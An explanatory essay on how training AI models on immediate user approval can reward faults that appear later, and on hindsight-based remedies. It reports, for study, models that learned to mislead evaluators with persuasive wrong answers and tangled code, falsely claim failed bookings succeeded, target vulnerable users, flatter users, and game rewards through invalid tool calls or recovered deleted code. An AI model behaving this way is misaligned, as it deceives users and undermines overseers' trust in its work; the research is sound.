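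Developers often limit how far training can move a system's outputs from those of the original model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how loose this limit should be for a given number of comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the limit or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. The limit should grow in proportion to the logarithm, so it should also roughly double. With a looser limit, the system may exploit errors in the reward model.

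Even that advice may give handover ratings too much credit. Aouad and colleagues assume that raters prefer the better output apart from random mistakes, which average out over many comparisons. But raters who can't see late faults make the same mistake every time, so it doesn't average out.

Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation more directly, such as *quantilizers*, which pick at random from the best-scoring share of the options rather than always taking the top one. With the random versions in the table above, picking at random from the better-rated half gives an average true value of 1.80, compared with 1.52 for taking the top-rated of ten. Picking at random from all the versions still does better, at 2.00, because in this example the wrong versions tend to get higher ratings from the start.

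Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the score as the work changes. They proved that small steps improve the true value if the score covers whatever people currently care about most relative to the resources it takes, and the system doesn't waste resources. In the effort model, a trainer who starts from an even split should reward only lasting quality until it gets 80% of the effort, and then stop. This requires the trainer to measure lasting quality, which a handover rating does badly.

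## What models learned when trained on users' immediate approval

The effort model predicts that training on handover ratings can raise the ratings while the work gets worse. To test this, researchers must judge the same AI model's work before and after training, using a standard that played no part in the training, such as an answer key. They have done this with fairly small models. For large commercial models, the evidence comes mostly from companies' own accounts and from records of conversations.

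### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards. One model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' replies. For programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they watched how people check code. The people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

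They then paid 35 people to check answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with Python experience to check programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the work came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers checked the verdicts against an answer key or, for programs, a full set of about 34 tests each.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong work accepted |
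|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models gave correct answers hardly more often than before, so improved accuracy explains little of the extra approval. Evaluators in the first row ended up being wrong more than half the time, which is worse than a coin toss.

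The evaluators didn't become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, against 540). When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead of approval, the models' answers improved, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. These results are good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

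After RLHF, the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions. Evaluators struggled to follow these programs and relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written by the model before RLHF for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find.

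The three-minute limit applied only to the final check. People with an hour would surely have caught more mistakes there, but the people whose judgements trained the first reward model had no time limit, and that training produced the largest rise in errors. Giving raters more time may therefore not be enough, although the reward model may also have copied careful judgements badly.

### A shop assistant that always says yes

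*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. In the main experiment, a small model, Llama-3-8b, helps a shopper who wants a certain feature, such as 5G, but can see only prices. The researchers told the model that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product didn't, or didn't say. They compared the original model with a version trained with RLHF to satisfy users.

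| What the assistant knew | Said the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before RLHF, when the assistant said that a product had the feature, it had information to support this 73% of the time. After RLHF, that figure fell to 39%. The three situations were equally common, so an assistant that always said yes would score 33%, which means the trained assistant's recommendation was nearly useless to the shopper. Over the same training, the share of replies with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

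The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions and used the probability of each answer to estimate what it believed. After RLHF, its claims to shoppers depended much less on those estimates. Confusion about the products therefore doesn't seem to be the main explanation, though the training could have caused some.

The comparison shows cause and effect, but in a setting where false claims are unusually tempting. Liang and colleagues chose the cheapest product because a shopper would be happiest to hear that it had everything. They also had another AI model count four kinds of misleading language, such as true statements that give a false impression. These rose by 27 to 58 percentage points in the shop, but by only 8 to 10 on a separate set of tasks for 100 kinds of assistant. People hardly agreed with one another about what qualified, so the false claims about features, which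 are easier to recognise, are stronger evidence.

A shopper would discover a missing feature soon after opening the box. The next section describes an experiment in which raters see this kind of result before they give their ratings.

### Simulated users with a thumbs-up button

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a model that behaved safely in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users and gave the model's replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, then repeated the process with new conversations.

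In one setting, a user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller might discover only at the airport that they had no booking. This behaviour is very close to Lang and colleagues' example of an agent that hides error messages.

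The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped falsely claiming success and instead talked users out of booking, which was harder to recognise as a fault. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In a setting that resembled therapy, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users and encouraged such behaviour only with them. Someone who read 10 conversations at random would have an 18% chance of seeing one of these users. Standard tests for toxic language and for *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

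The experiment shows what this training does when such users exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers invented them. Williams and colleagues call another of their settings unrealistic because its users enjoyed the harmful actions the assistant had encouraged. They found the same pattern in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Training over longer conversations of up to ten steps didn't make the harm noticeably worse, though that training was unstable.

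### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

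Adding a signal can have this effect even if nobody removes the old one. Suppose a developer trains the system in the effort model on the handover rating plus a better measure of lasting quality:

Reward = (√e₁ + 0.2√e₂) + 0.6√e₂

Lasting quality then has 0.8 times the weight of visible quality, and the best-scoring split has a true value of 2.03. If the developer adds a second approval signal identical to the first, the relative weight falls to 0.5 and the true value to 1.79.

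OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. In an A/B test, which compares how two groups of users respond to different versions, the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The A/B test used thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it measured much the same immediate approval that the training had rewarded and was unlikely to reveal the harm caused by pursuing that approval.

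This episode doesn't prove that the thumbs data caused the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI says only that each change may have played a part. It doesn't report testing the update without the thumbs reward. A post on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's earlier explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

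OpenAI's account of itself may leave things out, but its statement that it overruled its testers is easy to believe because it had little to gain from saying so. Its explanation of the cause is less certain. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, as calling any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI replies in effect that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both can be right, because a complaint is evidence of a fault but approval is weak evidence that there isn't one.

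### Training a coding model on its users

Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of people using it for real work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours. Their post is undated, but AI Beat discussed it in March 2026 in *the agent learns to dodge*.

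In an A/B test, the agent's edits remained in the codebase 2.28% more often with the newly trained model, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Such a test can show that switching models caused a change, but the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The new model also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied replies.

Whether an edit remains is a better measure than a thumbs-up because the user has had some time to work with the code. The post doesn't specify how much time, but it reports that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour. That is long enough to click on a broken dialog box but probably too short to discover that a function never stored its heartbeats. As with line survival, an edit may also remain because nobody has looked at it closely.

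RLinf, an open-source training project, uses a much shorter wait for code completion. Its *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* counts a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab within 10 seconds, which rewards suggestions that look right at a glance.

Composer also learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid tool calls, such as badly formed requests to read a file, on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded examples containing these calls, so they went unpenalized. If a good result scores +1 and a bad one −1, a model with a 30% chance of success averages −0.4 by trying, while a discarded example gives 0. An invalid call therefore yields a higher average score whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

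Later, the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward again.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than simulated tests, and that each attempted shortcut works like a bug report. This is plausible for shortcuts that annoy someone within the hour or show up on a chart Cursor monitors. But the model is not penalized for a fault that appears after the last feedback arrives, just as it once was not penalized for a discarded tool call, and Cursor can report only the shortcuts it found.

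### Ratings and regret in real conversations

The largest study of real users is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic and its academic partners. The researchers looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude models that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

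To see what users thought, the researchers examined more than 500,000 interactions that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average. The results differed when there were signs that harm had already happened:

- When users seemed to have adopted a false belief, their ratings were still above average.
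- When they seemed to have acted or made judgements against their own values, their ratings were well below average.

In a separate sample, people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then complained that "it wasn't me". The study compares different conversations, and nobody was asked to rate the same advice twice, so it only suggests a difference between ratings at handover and in hindsight. Conversations were also often classed as harmful because the user expressed regret, which partly explains their low ratings.

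The findings are therefore correlations. People who ask for reassurance may give more thumbs-up whatever reply they receive. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across topics, so the choice of topic is an unlikely explanation, but they couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. They also couldn't see any regret that came after the conversation ended.

The result for false beliefs may matter more than the result for regret, because a later rating helps only if the rater has learned something in the meantime. Most people who had adopted a false belief kept believing it, so they might have given another thumbs-up if asked again later.

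### Whether automatic tests avoid the problem

For many coding tasks, developers can train models on test results instead of raters' approval. This should avoid rewarding flattery, because a confident explanation can't make a failing program pass a test. But test results, like ratings, reflect the work only as it is at handover, so they can miss faults that appear later.

In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward came from two tests and not from anyone's opinion, yet people still accepted more of the wrong programs. More tests would probably have helped a great deal. A program that fails on half of all inputs has a 25% chance of passing two random tests and almost no chance of passing 34. One that fails on a single input in 50 would pass two random tests 96% of the time, and all 34 about half the time. A long list of tests therefore removes most bad programs but can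 easily miss the rare faults that take longest to appear.

Models can also pass tests in ways the task's designers never intended. According to the website Random Chaos, Cursor trained Composer 2.5 by deleting features from projects and rewarding the model for rebuilding them so that the existing tests passed. The model sometimes recovered details of the deleted code from leftover files, including compiled Java. The recovered code could be sound, since it came from the original, but this training rewarded a skill that would be useless when a user asks for a new feature, because there would be no deleted copy to find.

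The booking experiment shows that training on users' approval can teach a model to hide an error. It is less clear whether training on tests does the same. In CodeThread, agents sometimes returned an empty value where the developers' code reported an error. An empty value can let a program continue and pass a test where an error would have stopped it, so training on tests may explain this. Models may also have copied the habit from human code.

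Researchers could separate these explanations by training two copies of a model on the same tasks. One copy would get ordinary tests, and the other would also get tests with malformed inputs that the program must reject. If only the first copy began to hide errors on new tasks, the choice of tests would be the likely cause. A similar comparison could measure whether the first copy's code is harder to extend. The tangled programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues are weak evidence that it would be, but in CodeThread, complexity was a poor predictor of how hard code was to extend.

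### Whether current models behave the same way

The controlled experiments used small models from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the study by Wen and colleagues with a 2026 model. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes might be harder to notice, and it might be better at finding shortcuts. We can't tell from the small models which of these effects is largest.

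*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) gives newer but indirect evidence. When a person asked a model to reconsider an answer, the model tended to treat the request as a sign that it had been wrong. The researchers say this fits training that rewards agreement, but they couldn't examine the models' internals, so this explanation remains a guess. When a model changes its answer after being asked "Are you sure?", it may be deferring to the person rather than correcting a mistake.

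Commercial developers also combine many rewards, while the laboratory experiments mostly maximised one. Sharma and colleagues tested how much this matters with a reward model of the same size as Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. The share of chosen replies that were harmful changed little when there were more to choose from.

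So this reward model pushed much less strongly towards harmful replies than the users' thumbs-up ratings might suggest, but it didn't eliminate those replies. The prompts were artificial, and the researchers only selected replies and didn't train a new model on the scores. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that commercial training produces effects as large as those in the shop experiment.

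A developer can check its own models by repeating the human evaluation on versions from before and after RLHF. The comparison should use the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept, since overall approval can rise for good reasons. Detecting an increase from 30% to 40% at the usual statistical standards takes about 350 wrong outputs from each version. At ten minutes per output, evaluators would need about 120 hours in total.

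## Collecting ratings after the consequences are known

In the shop experiment, customers rated the assistant before they could know whether the product had the feature they wanted. To get ratings that reflect the outcome, a trainer can wait for it, simulate it, or predict it from early signs. Waiting gives the most trustworthy information but takes as long as the outcome takes to appear. Simulation takes minutes, but its accuracy depends on the simulator. A prediction from early signs can be accurate until someone trains a model to raise the predicted score.

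### Simulating what the customer would find out

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested simulated outcomes in a shop much like the one above. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The *foresight value* of a conversation is how well the user should expect things to go, given what they believe when it ends. The *hindsight value* is how well things go on average in a simulation of what happens next.

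An assistant can raise the foresight value just by making the user more optimistic, as the reassurance in the effort model did. The simulator therefore must not base the outcome on anything the assistant said. Suppose the assistant claims that a 4K television has 8K resolution. A simulator given the conversation may treat the claim as true and describe a happy customer, whereas one given only the product listing will report a 4K television. The claim still influences which television the customer buys, but not the resolution that television turns out to have.

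The researchers built three settings, in which an assistant recommended products, restaurants or online courses. Each customer could choose one of three options or none. Every option had a price and eight features, and the assistant could see them all, although the listing sometimes left a feature unspecified. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers. It talked to the assistants of two competing shops, decided what to buy and chose the shop it preferred. In the hindsight version, it chose between the shops after learning whether its purchase met its requirement.

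*Utility* measures how well the customer really did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying something that has the feature scores the lowest price of any option that has it, divided by the price paid. If the customer needs 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

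These shop results are for Llama-2-7b, with satisfaction and utility both on scales from −1 to 1. PPO trains the assistant against a reward model, as in ordinary RLHF, while DPO trains it directly on the customers' choices.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated outcomes | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
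| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated outcomes | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Customers of the assistant trained on immediate ratings were almost perfectly satisfied, but they would have been better off buying nothing. Training on ratings given after simulated outcomes made customers' utility positive, even when the small model behind the assistant also simulated the outcomes. This matters because a developer training its best model has no better model to use as a simulator. Another model, Llama-3-8b, showed the same pattern for restaurants and courses.

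Training in the shop also affected the model's answers on other tasks. On HaluEval, which tests whether models recognise invented statements, the original Llama-3-8b got 57% of the question-answering items right. Training on immediate ratings lowered this to 50%, while training on simulated outcomes gave 58%. On a similar test from another benchmark, training on simulated outcomes raised accuracy from 41% to 52%. Simulated outcomes therefore avoided the damage that immediate ratings did to truthfulness, and they may have made the model more truthful.

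### The same purchase rated twice

Liang and colleagues had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8b. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) | Trained on simulated outcomes (RLHS) |
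|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the product) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer either version. Even if the difference of 0.05 is real, detecting it would take more than 6,000 people in each group, and the result would favour the worse assistant. The second ratings showed a clear difference with only about 100 people in each group.

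This is good evidence that hindsight ratings can correct a bad incentive, but the models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters. The human participants could only ask about the feature, ask about the price or decide, and they read replies that the researchers had generated beforehand. The session took about five minutes, and nobody spent their own money.

The outcome was also unusually easy to simulate, because the simulator only had to look up whether the product had the feature. Simulating the effects of a pension or a change of diet requires knowledge of how markets or bodies behave. If the same model gives the advice and simulates the outcome, gaps in its knowledge will often affect both. A model without the information that bromide builds up in the body will neither warn a user about it nor simulate the poisoning.

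The assistant can exploit a simulator's errors even when the conversation is hidden from the simulator. If a simulator makes market crashes too rare, training will favour riskier portfolios, even though the assistant never says anything false about them.

One of the paper's examples shows another gap. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which both a $950 model and a $770 model had. The assistant trained on simulated outcomes mentioned only the $950 model. The customer bought it and would have been content, because the simulated outcome covered only the product they chose. People who follow real advice likewise rarely find out how the alternative would have gone. A simulation can show them, and the researchers also tested a version that revealed everything about all the options.

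### How far ahead the rater has to see

Liang and colleagues give a formula for how much a rater can miss by seeing only the first N months. Suppose each month is worth between 0 and 1 to the user, and each month's value counts for γ times as much as the previous month's. The measured difference between two pieces of advice can then be wrong by at most:

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

| Months the rater sees | Largest error, γ = 0.9 | Largest error, γ = 0.99 |
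|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 99 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 88 |
| 36 | 0.2 | 69 |
| 120 | below 0.001 | 30 |

The maximum possible total is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. Three years of follow-up therefore leave at most 2% of the possible value unmeasured when γ is 0.9, but up to 69% when γ is 0.99. Reducing that 69% to 2% would take about 32 years of follow-up.

The effect on comparisons also depends heavily on γ. In the usual model of raters' choices, someone who could see the whole future would prefer advice that is better by 1 point about 73% of the time. For a rater who sees only three years of follow-up, the figure must lie between 69% and 77% if γ is 0.9, but it could be almost anything from 0% to 100% if γ is 0.99.

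The reassuring column depends on a discount factor that gives distant harm little weight. At 0.9 a month, a loss of $1,000 in five years counts as $1.80 today, while at 0.99 it counts as $547. A factor of 0.9 is therefore unsuitable for planning a pension. When advice matters in old age, even a rater who sees three accurate years may miss most of the possible harm. Any simulator errors would add to the problem, because the formula assumes that those years are accurate.

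### Waiting for real results

Collecting ratings after a real outcome doesn't require a simulator, but someone has to connect the outcome to the advice. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* with a browser extension called BITE. It asks people to rate a chatbot conversation, then monitors their Gmail for messages on the same topic. If a message shares enough words with the conversation, BITE asks for a second rating. For example, a booking confirmation might prompt someone to reconsider travel advice from two days earlier.

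Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework, and collected a second trust rating for 71, after an average of 44 hours. Trust changed in 40 of those 71, falling in 32 and rising in 8. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the employer had repealed it.

The fall in trust is weak evidence that handover ratings are too generous. Of the five qualities tested, only trust changed significantly, and barely so (p = 0.045). Five independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a fifth of the time.

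A matching email also doesn't show that the person followed the advice, or that the advice caused what happened. An A/B test can partly address this by showing which of two model versions leads to better results on average. But if someone asked 30 questions before losing money, the test doesn't show which answer caused the loss, and training usually needs ratings of individual answers.

Missing ratings can distort the results even more. Suppose 1,000 people take advice, which works out well for 700 and badly for 300. Six months later, 40% of the satisfied users answer a survey, but only 10% of the dissatisfied users do, because most of them have left the service. The developer receives 280 good ratings and 30 bad ones, so the advice appears to succeed about 90% of the time instead of 70%. If dissatisfied users were more likely to answer than satisfied ones, the survey would understate the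 success rate instead.

The developer can't tell from the 310 answers alone which has happened. The true success rate could be anywhere from 28% to 97%, depending on the results of the 690 people who didn't answer. The developer can narrow this range by picking 100 of those 690 at random and trying hard to reach them, with phone calls or payment if necessary. About 61 of the 100 would report a good result. Applying that share to all 690 gives an overall estimate of 70%, which matches the true rate.

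The developer may also have replaced the model before the results arrive. Online experiments typically last between three days and three months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. If a developer releases a new model every three months, a result that takes two years to arrive describes a model eight versions old. That result can still help train the next model if the old and new models make the same kind of mistake. A fund with high fees will be as bad a recommendation in two years as it is now, so a result showing this could still be useful, but a quirk of one old model may never recur.

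### Allowing for results that are still to come

Advertisers face a milder version of the same problem. Someone who clicks an advertisement today may buy the product three weeks later, so a system that records "no purchase" tonight will often be wrong. *DMRL* (2026) lists several remedies from this field, including methods that correct the record if a purchase is made later and methods that account for how long the system has been waiting.

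The second idea carries over easily to late faults. Suppose 10% of accepted answers contain a fault that somebody will eventually report, and half of the remaining faults appear in each 60-day period. After 60 days without a complaint, the chance that an answer is faulty has fallen from 10% to:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 5.3%

After 180 days it is 1.4%. A trainer can use these figures as labels instead of treating every answer without a complaint as good. The Kaplan-Meier method makes a similar adjustment for code that has been observed for only a short time.

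If half of the faults take at least ten years to appear, 180 days without complaints lower the chance of a fault only from 10% to 9.7%, so the model learns almost nothing from the lack of complaints. The calculation also requires past data on how long faults take to appear, and it misses faults that nobody notices.

### Training on what users do next

Several recent training methods use hindsight, but usually about consequences that arrive within seconds. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a judging model examines what followed an assistant's action, such as a user's correction or a tool's output. If this reveals something useful, the judge writes a short hint about what the assistant missed. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores the same recorded action with and without information about its consequence. In one example, an agent in a simulated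 house takes an apple from a cabinet, and the hindsight version adds the message that the agent now holds the apple.

These methods should help with errors that show up at once, but they won't reveal that a function is hard to extend.

A later rating can also be attached to the wrong reply. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on a chat model in commercial use, reports that users often ignored a helpful clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer. A model trained to predict those ratings therefore scored long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so the ratings rewarded flattery. The developers decided that such signals were unsuitable for direct training and used them only as additional scores when ranking candidate replies.

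*Learning through Discernment* (2026) proposes learning from what people do, such as buying, editing, returning or cancelling. A polite customer may thank a useless assistant but won't buy anything, and a return can reveal a fault that the customer couldn't see at first. These actions are also biased, since someone may keep a bad product because returning it is too much trouble. The paper leaves open whether the idea works over long periods.

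### Predicting late results from early signs

Economists have a more systematic way to use early signs. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) describes how to predict a long-term result from several short-term results taken together. The prediction is called the *surrogate index*. A researcher first fits it to old data that includes both kinds of result. In a new experiment, the researcher measures only the short-term results and compares the predictions for the two groups.

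Athey and colleagues applied the index to a job training programme in California with nine years of data. Employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's long-term effect on employment. The standard error was also 35% smaller, because the prediction leaves out much of the random variation in people's later careers. Without the index, an experiment would need more than twice as many people to be as precise.

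A software team could use the same method for code. Suppose its records show that 40% of AI-written changes that somebody edits within a week need a repair within six months, compared with 10% of those that nobody edits. If people edit 20% of the current agent's changes in the first week, the index predicts that 16% will need a repair. If they edit 30% of a new agent's changes, it predicts 19%. The team can compare the two predictions after a week instead of waiting six months to count repairs.

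*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the method, which in this example mean:

- Nothing else differs systematically between the changes given to each agent. Random assignment ensures this.
- The choice of agent affects later repairs only through the early edits.
- Early edits predict repairs as well now as they did in the old data.

Early signs are often good enough for product decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix and concluded that testing more ideas quickly was probably worth the loss of reliability. Sigerson and colleagues report that the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months in 95% of those experiments. Most of the experts at their workshop thought it rare for a change to help at first and do harm later. They also found it hard to beat the simplest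 surrogate, which is an early measurement of the outcome of interest.

Latent faults may be an exception, since the experts named content quality as an area where reversals are more common. For a random group of users, Facebook turned off parts of its ranking system that penalised low-quality content such as clickbait. After a month, these users were more active on most measures, but after two years they were less active. The evidence that reversals are rare is also incomplete, because long experiments are expensive and companies tend to stop a test early if the results are very bad.

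### When training targets the prediction

The surrogate index is most likely to fail when a developer uses it as a reward. In the code example, an agent could learn to avoid early edits by writing long, tangled changes that colleagues prefer to leave alone. Suppose people now edit only 10% of its changes in the first week, so the index predicts repairs for 13%, down from 16%. But if 25% of the unedited changes now need repairs, the real figure is:

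0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 26.5%

The second and third assumptions have failed. Training changed later repairs in a way that early edits don't show, and an unedited change no longer means what it meant in the old data. One of the experts gave Sigerson and colleagues a similar example. A company might find that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, then send everybody a notification every 7 days. The notifications raise 7-day activity without giving anyone a better reason to stay.

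Hidden causes can make the index misleading even before any training. People with more free time, for example, use a service more now and later, so the old data exaggerates how much extra use today increases use next year. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a change to the service could then increase early engagement while fewer people stay in the long term.

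Optimising the index can work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to decide which customers a company should target. A policy based on the index improved on the company's existing practice, while one based directly on revenue from the first one to six months showed no detectable improvement. Sigerson and colleagues add that a comparison with the policy learned from real long-term results had little statistical power. But a language model has far more ways to exploit an error in the index than a targeting policy does, because it can change every sentence it writes, while the policy only chooses whom to target.

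An index is therefore safest when used to compare finished models that were not trained on it. A developer that does train on it should follow at least some users of each new model until the real results arrive, then refit the index. The workshop's experts agreed that validating a surrogate index requires at least a few long experiments.

### Sound advice with bad luck

Someone who has seen a bad result tends to think worse of the decision that led to it, even if the decision was sensible. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to judge medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician chose an operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the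 same things in both versions.

Telling raters to ignore luck may not be enough. Of eight students asked afterwards, seven said outcomes should not count, but they had still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The difference in ratings between endings was large, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. It was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count.

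Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. The customer in the simulated shop was in this position, and could tell from a missing feature that the assistant had said something false or careless. Luck played no part there, so the good results of RLHS don't show how well hindsight ratings would work for investments or surgery, where luck affects the outcome.

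Much of the luck in outcomes averages out if the trainer has many cases and the ratings are proportional to the results. It may not average out when raters only choose the better of two outcomes. Suppose a risky plan gains $100 in nine futures out of ten and loses $2,000 in the tenth, for an average loss of $110. The plan looks better than doing nothing in nine of the ten futures, so a model trained on those choices will learn to recommend it. The trainer can avoid this by averaging the results of many simulated futures before each comparison.

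| Futures averaged in each comparison | Chance that the risky plan looks better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 100 | 2% |

Averaging over simulated outcomes helps only if the simulator gets the probabilities roughly right. With real outcomes, the trainer can average over many people who received similar advice, but this helps much less with investments, because investors tend to have good or bad luck at the same time.

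Another remedy is to hide the outcome from the person judging the advice. One person uses bad outcomes to find advice to review, and adds similar cases that ended well. Someone else then judges each case from the original question and answer, without knowing how it ended. *OpenClaw-RL* has a simpler safeguard, an instruction to the judging model not to treat a tool's result as something the assistant should already have known.

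### Choosing a procedure for each lag

The boundaries in this table are approximate.

| Lag | Example | Main procedure | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a few days | A missing product feature or a failed booking | Wait for the result, then ask for a rating | Contact a random sample of people who don't answer |
| Weeks to a few months | A bug in code or a false claim in a report | Wait, and allow for faults that have not appeared yet | Compare model versions assigned at random |
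| Several months to two years | Code that becomes expensive to maintain | Predict from early signs | Keep the prediction out of training, and run a few long experiments |
| Many years | A pension plan or advice about a chronic illness | Simulate many futures and average them | Test the simulator on old cases whose results are known |

For code, a team can also expose some late faults early by giving an agent follow-on tasks straight away, which produces real consequences to rate.

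A developer should record real outcomes even when they take many years to appear. A result that arrives in ten years will be too late to correct the model that gave the advice, but the developer can use it to correct the simulator used to train later models. The developer could start much sooner by checking the simulator's first-year predictions, such as what fees a client will pay or whether a patient will keep taking a medicine. A simulator that gets the first year wrong is unlikely to be right about the thirtieth, though accurate first-year predictions don't guarantee accurate later ones.
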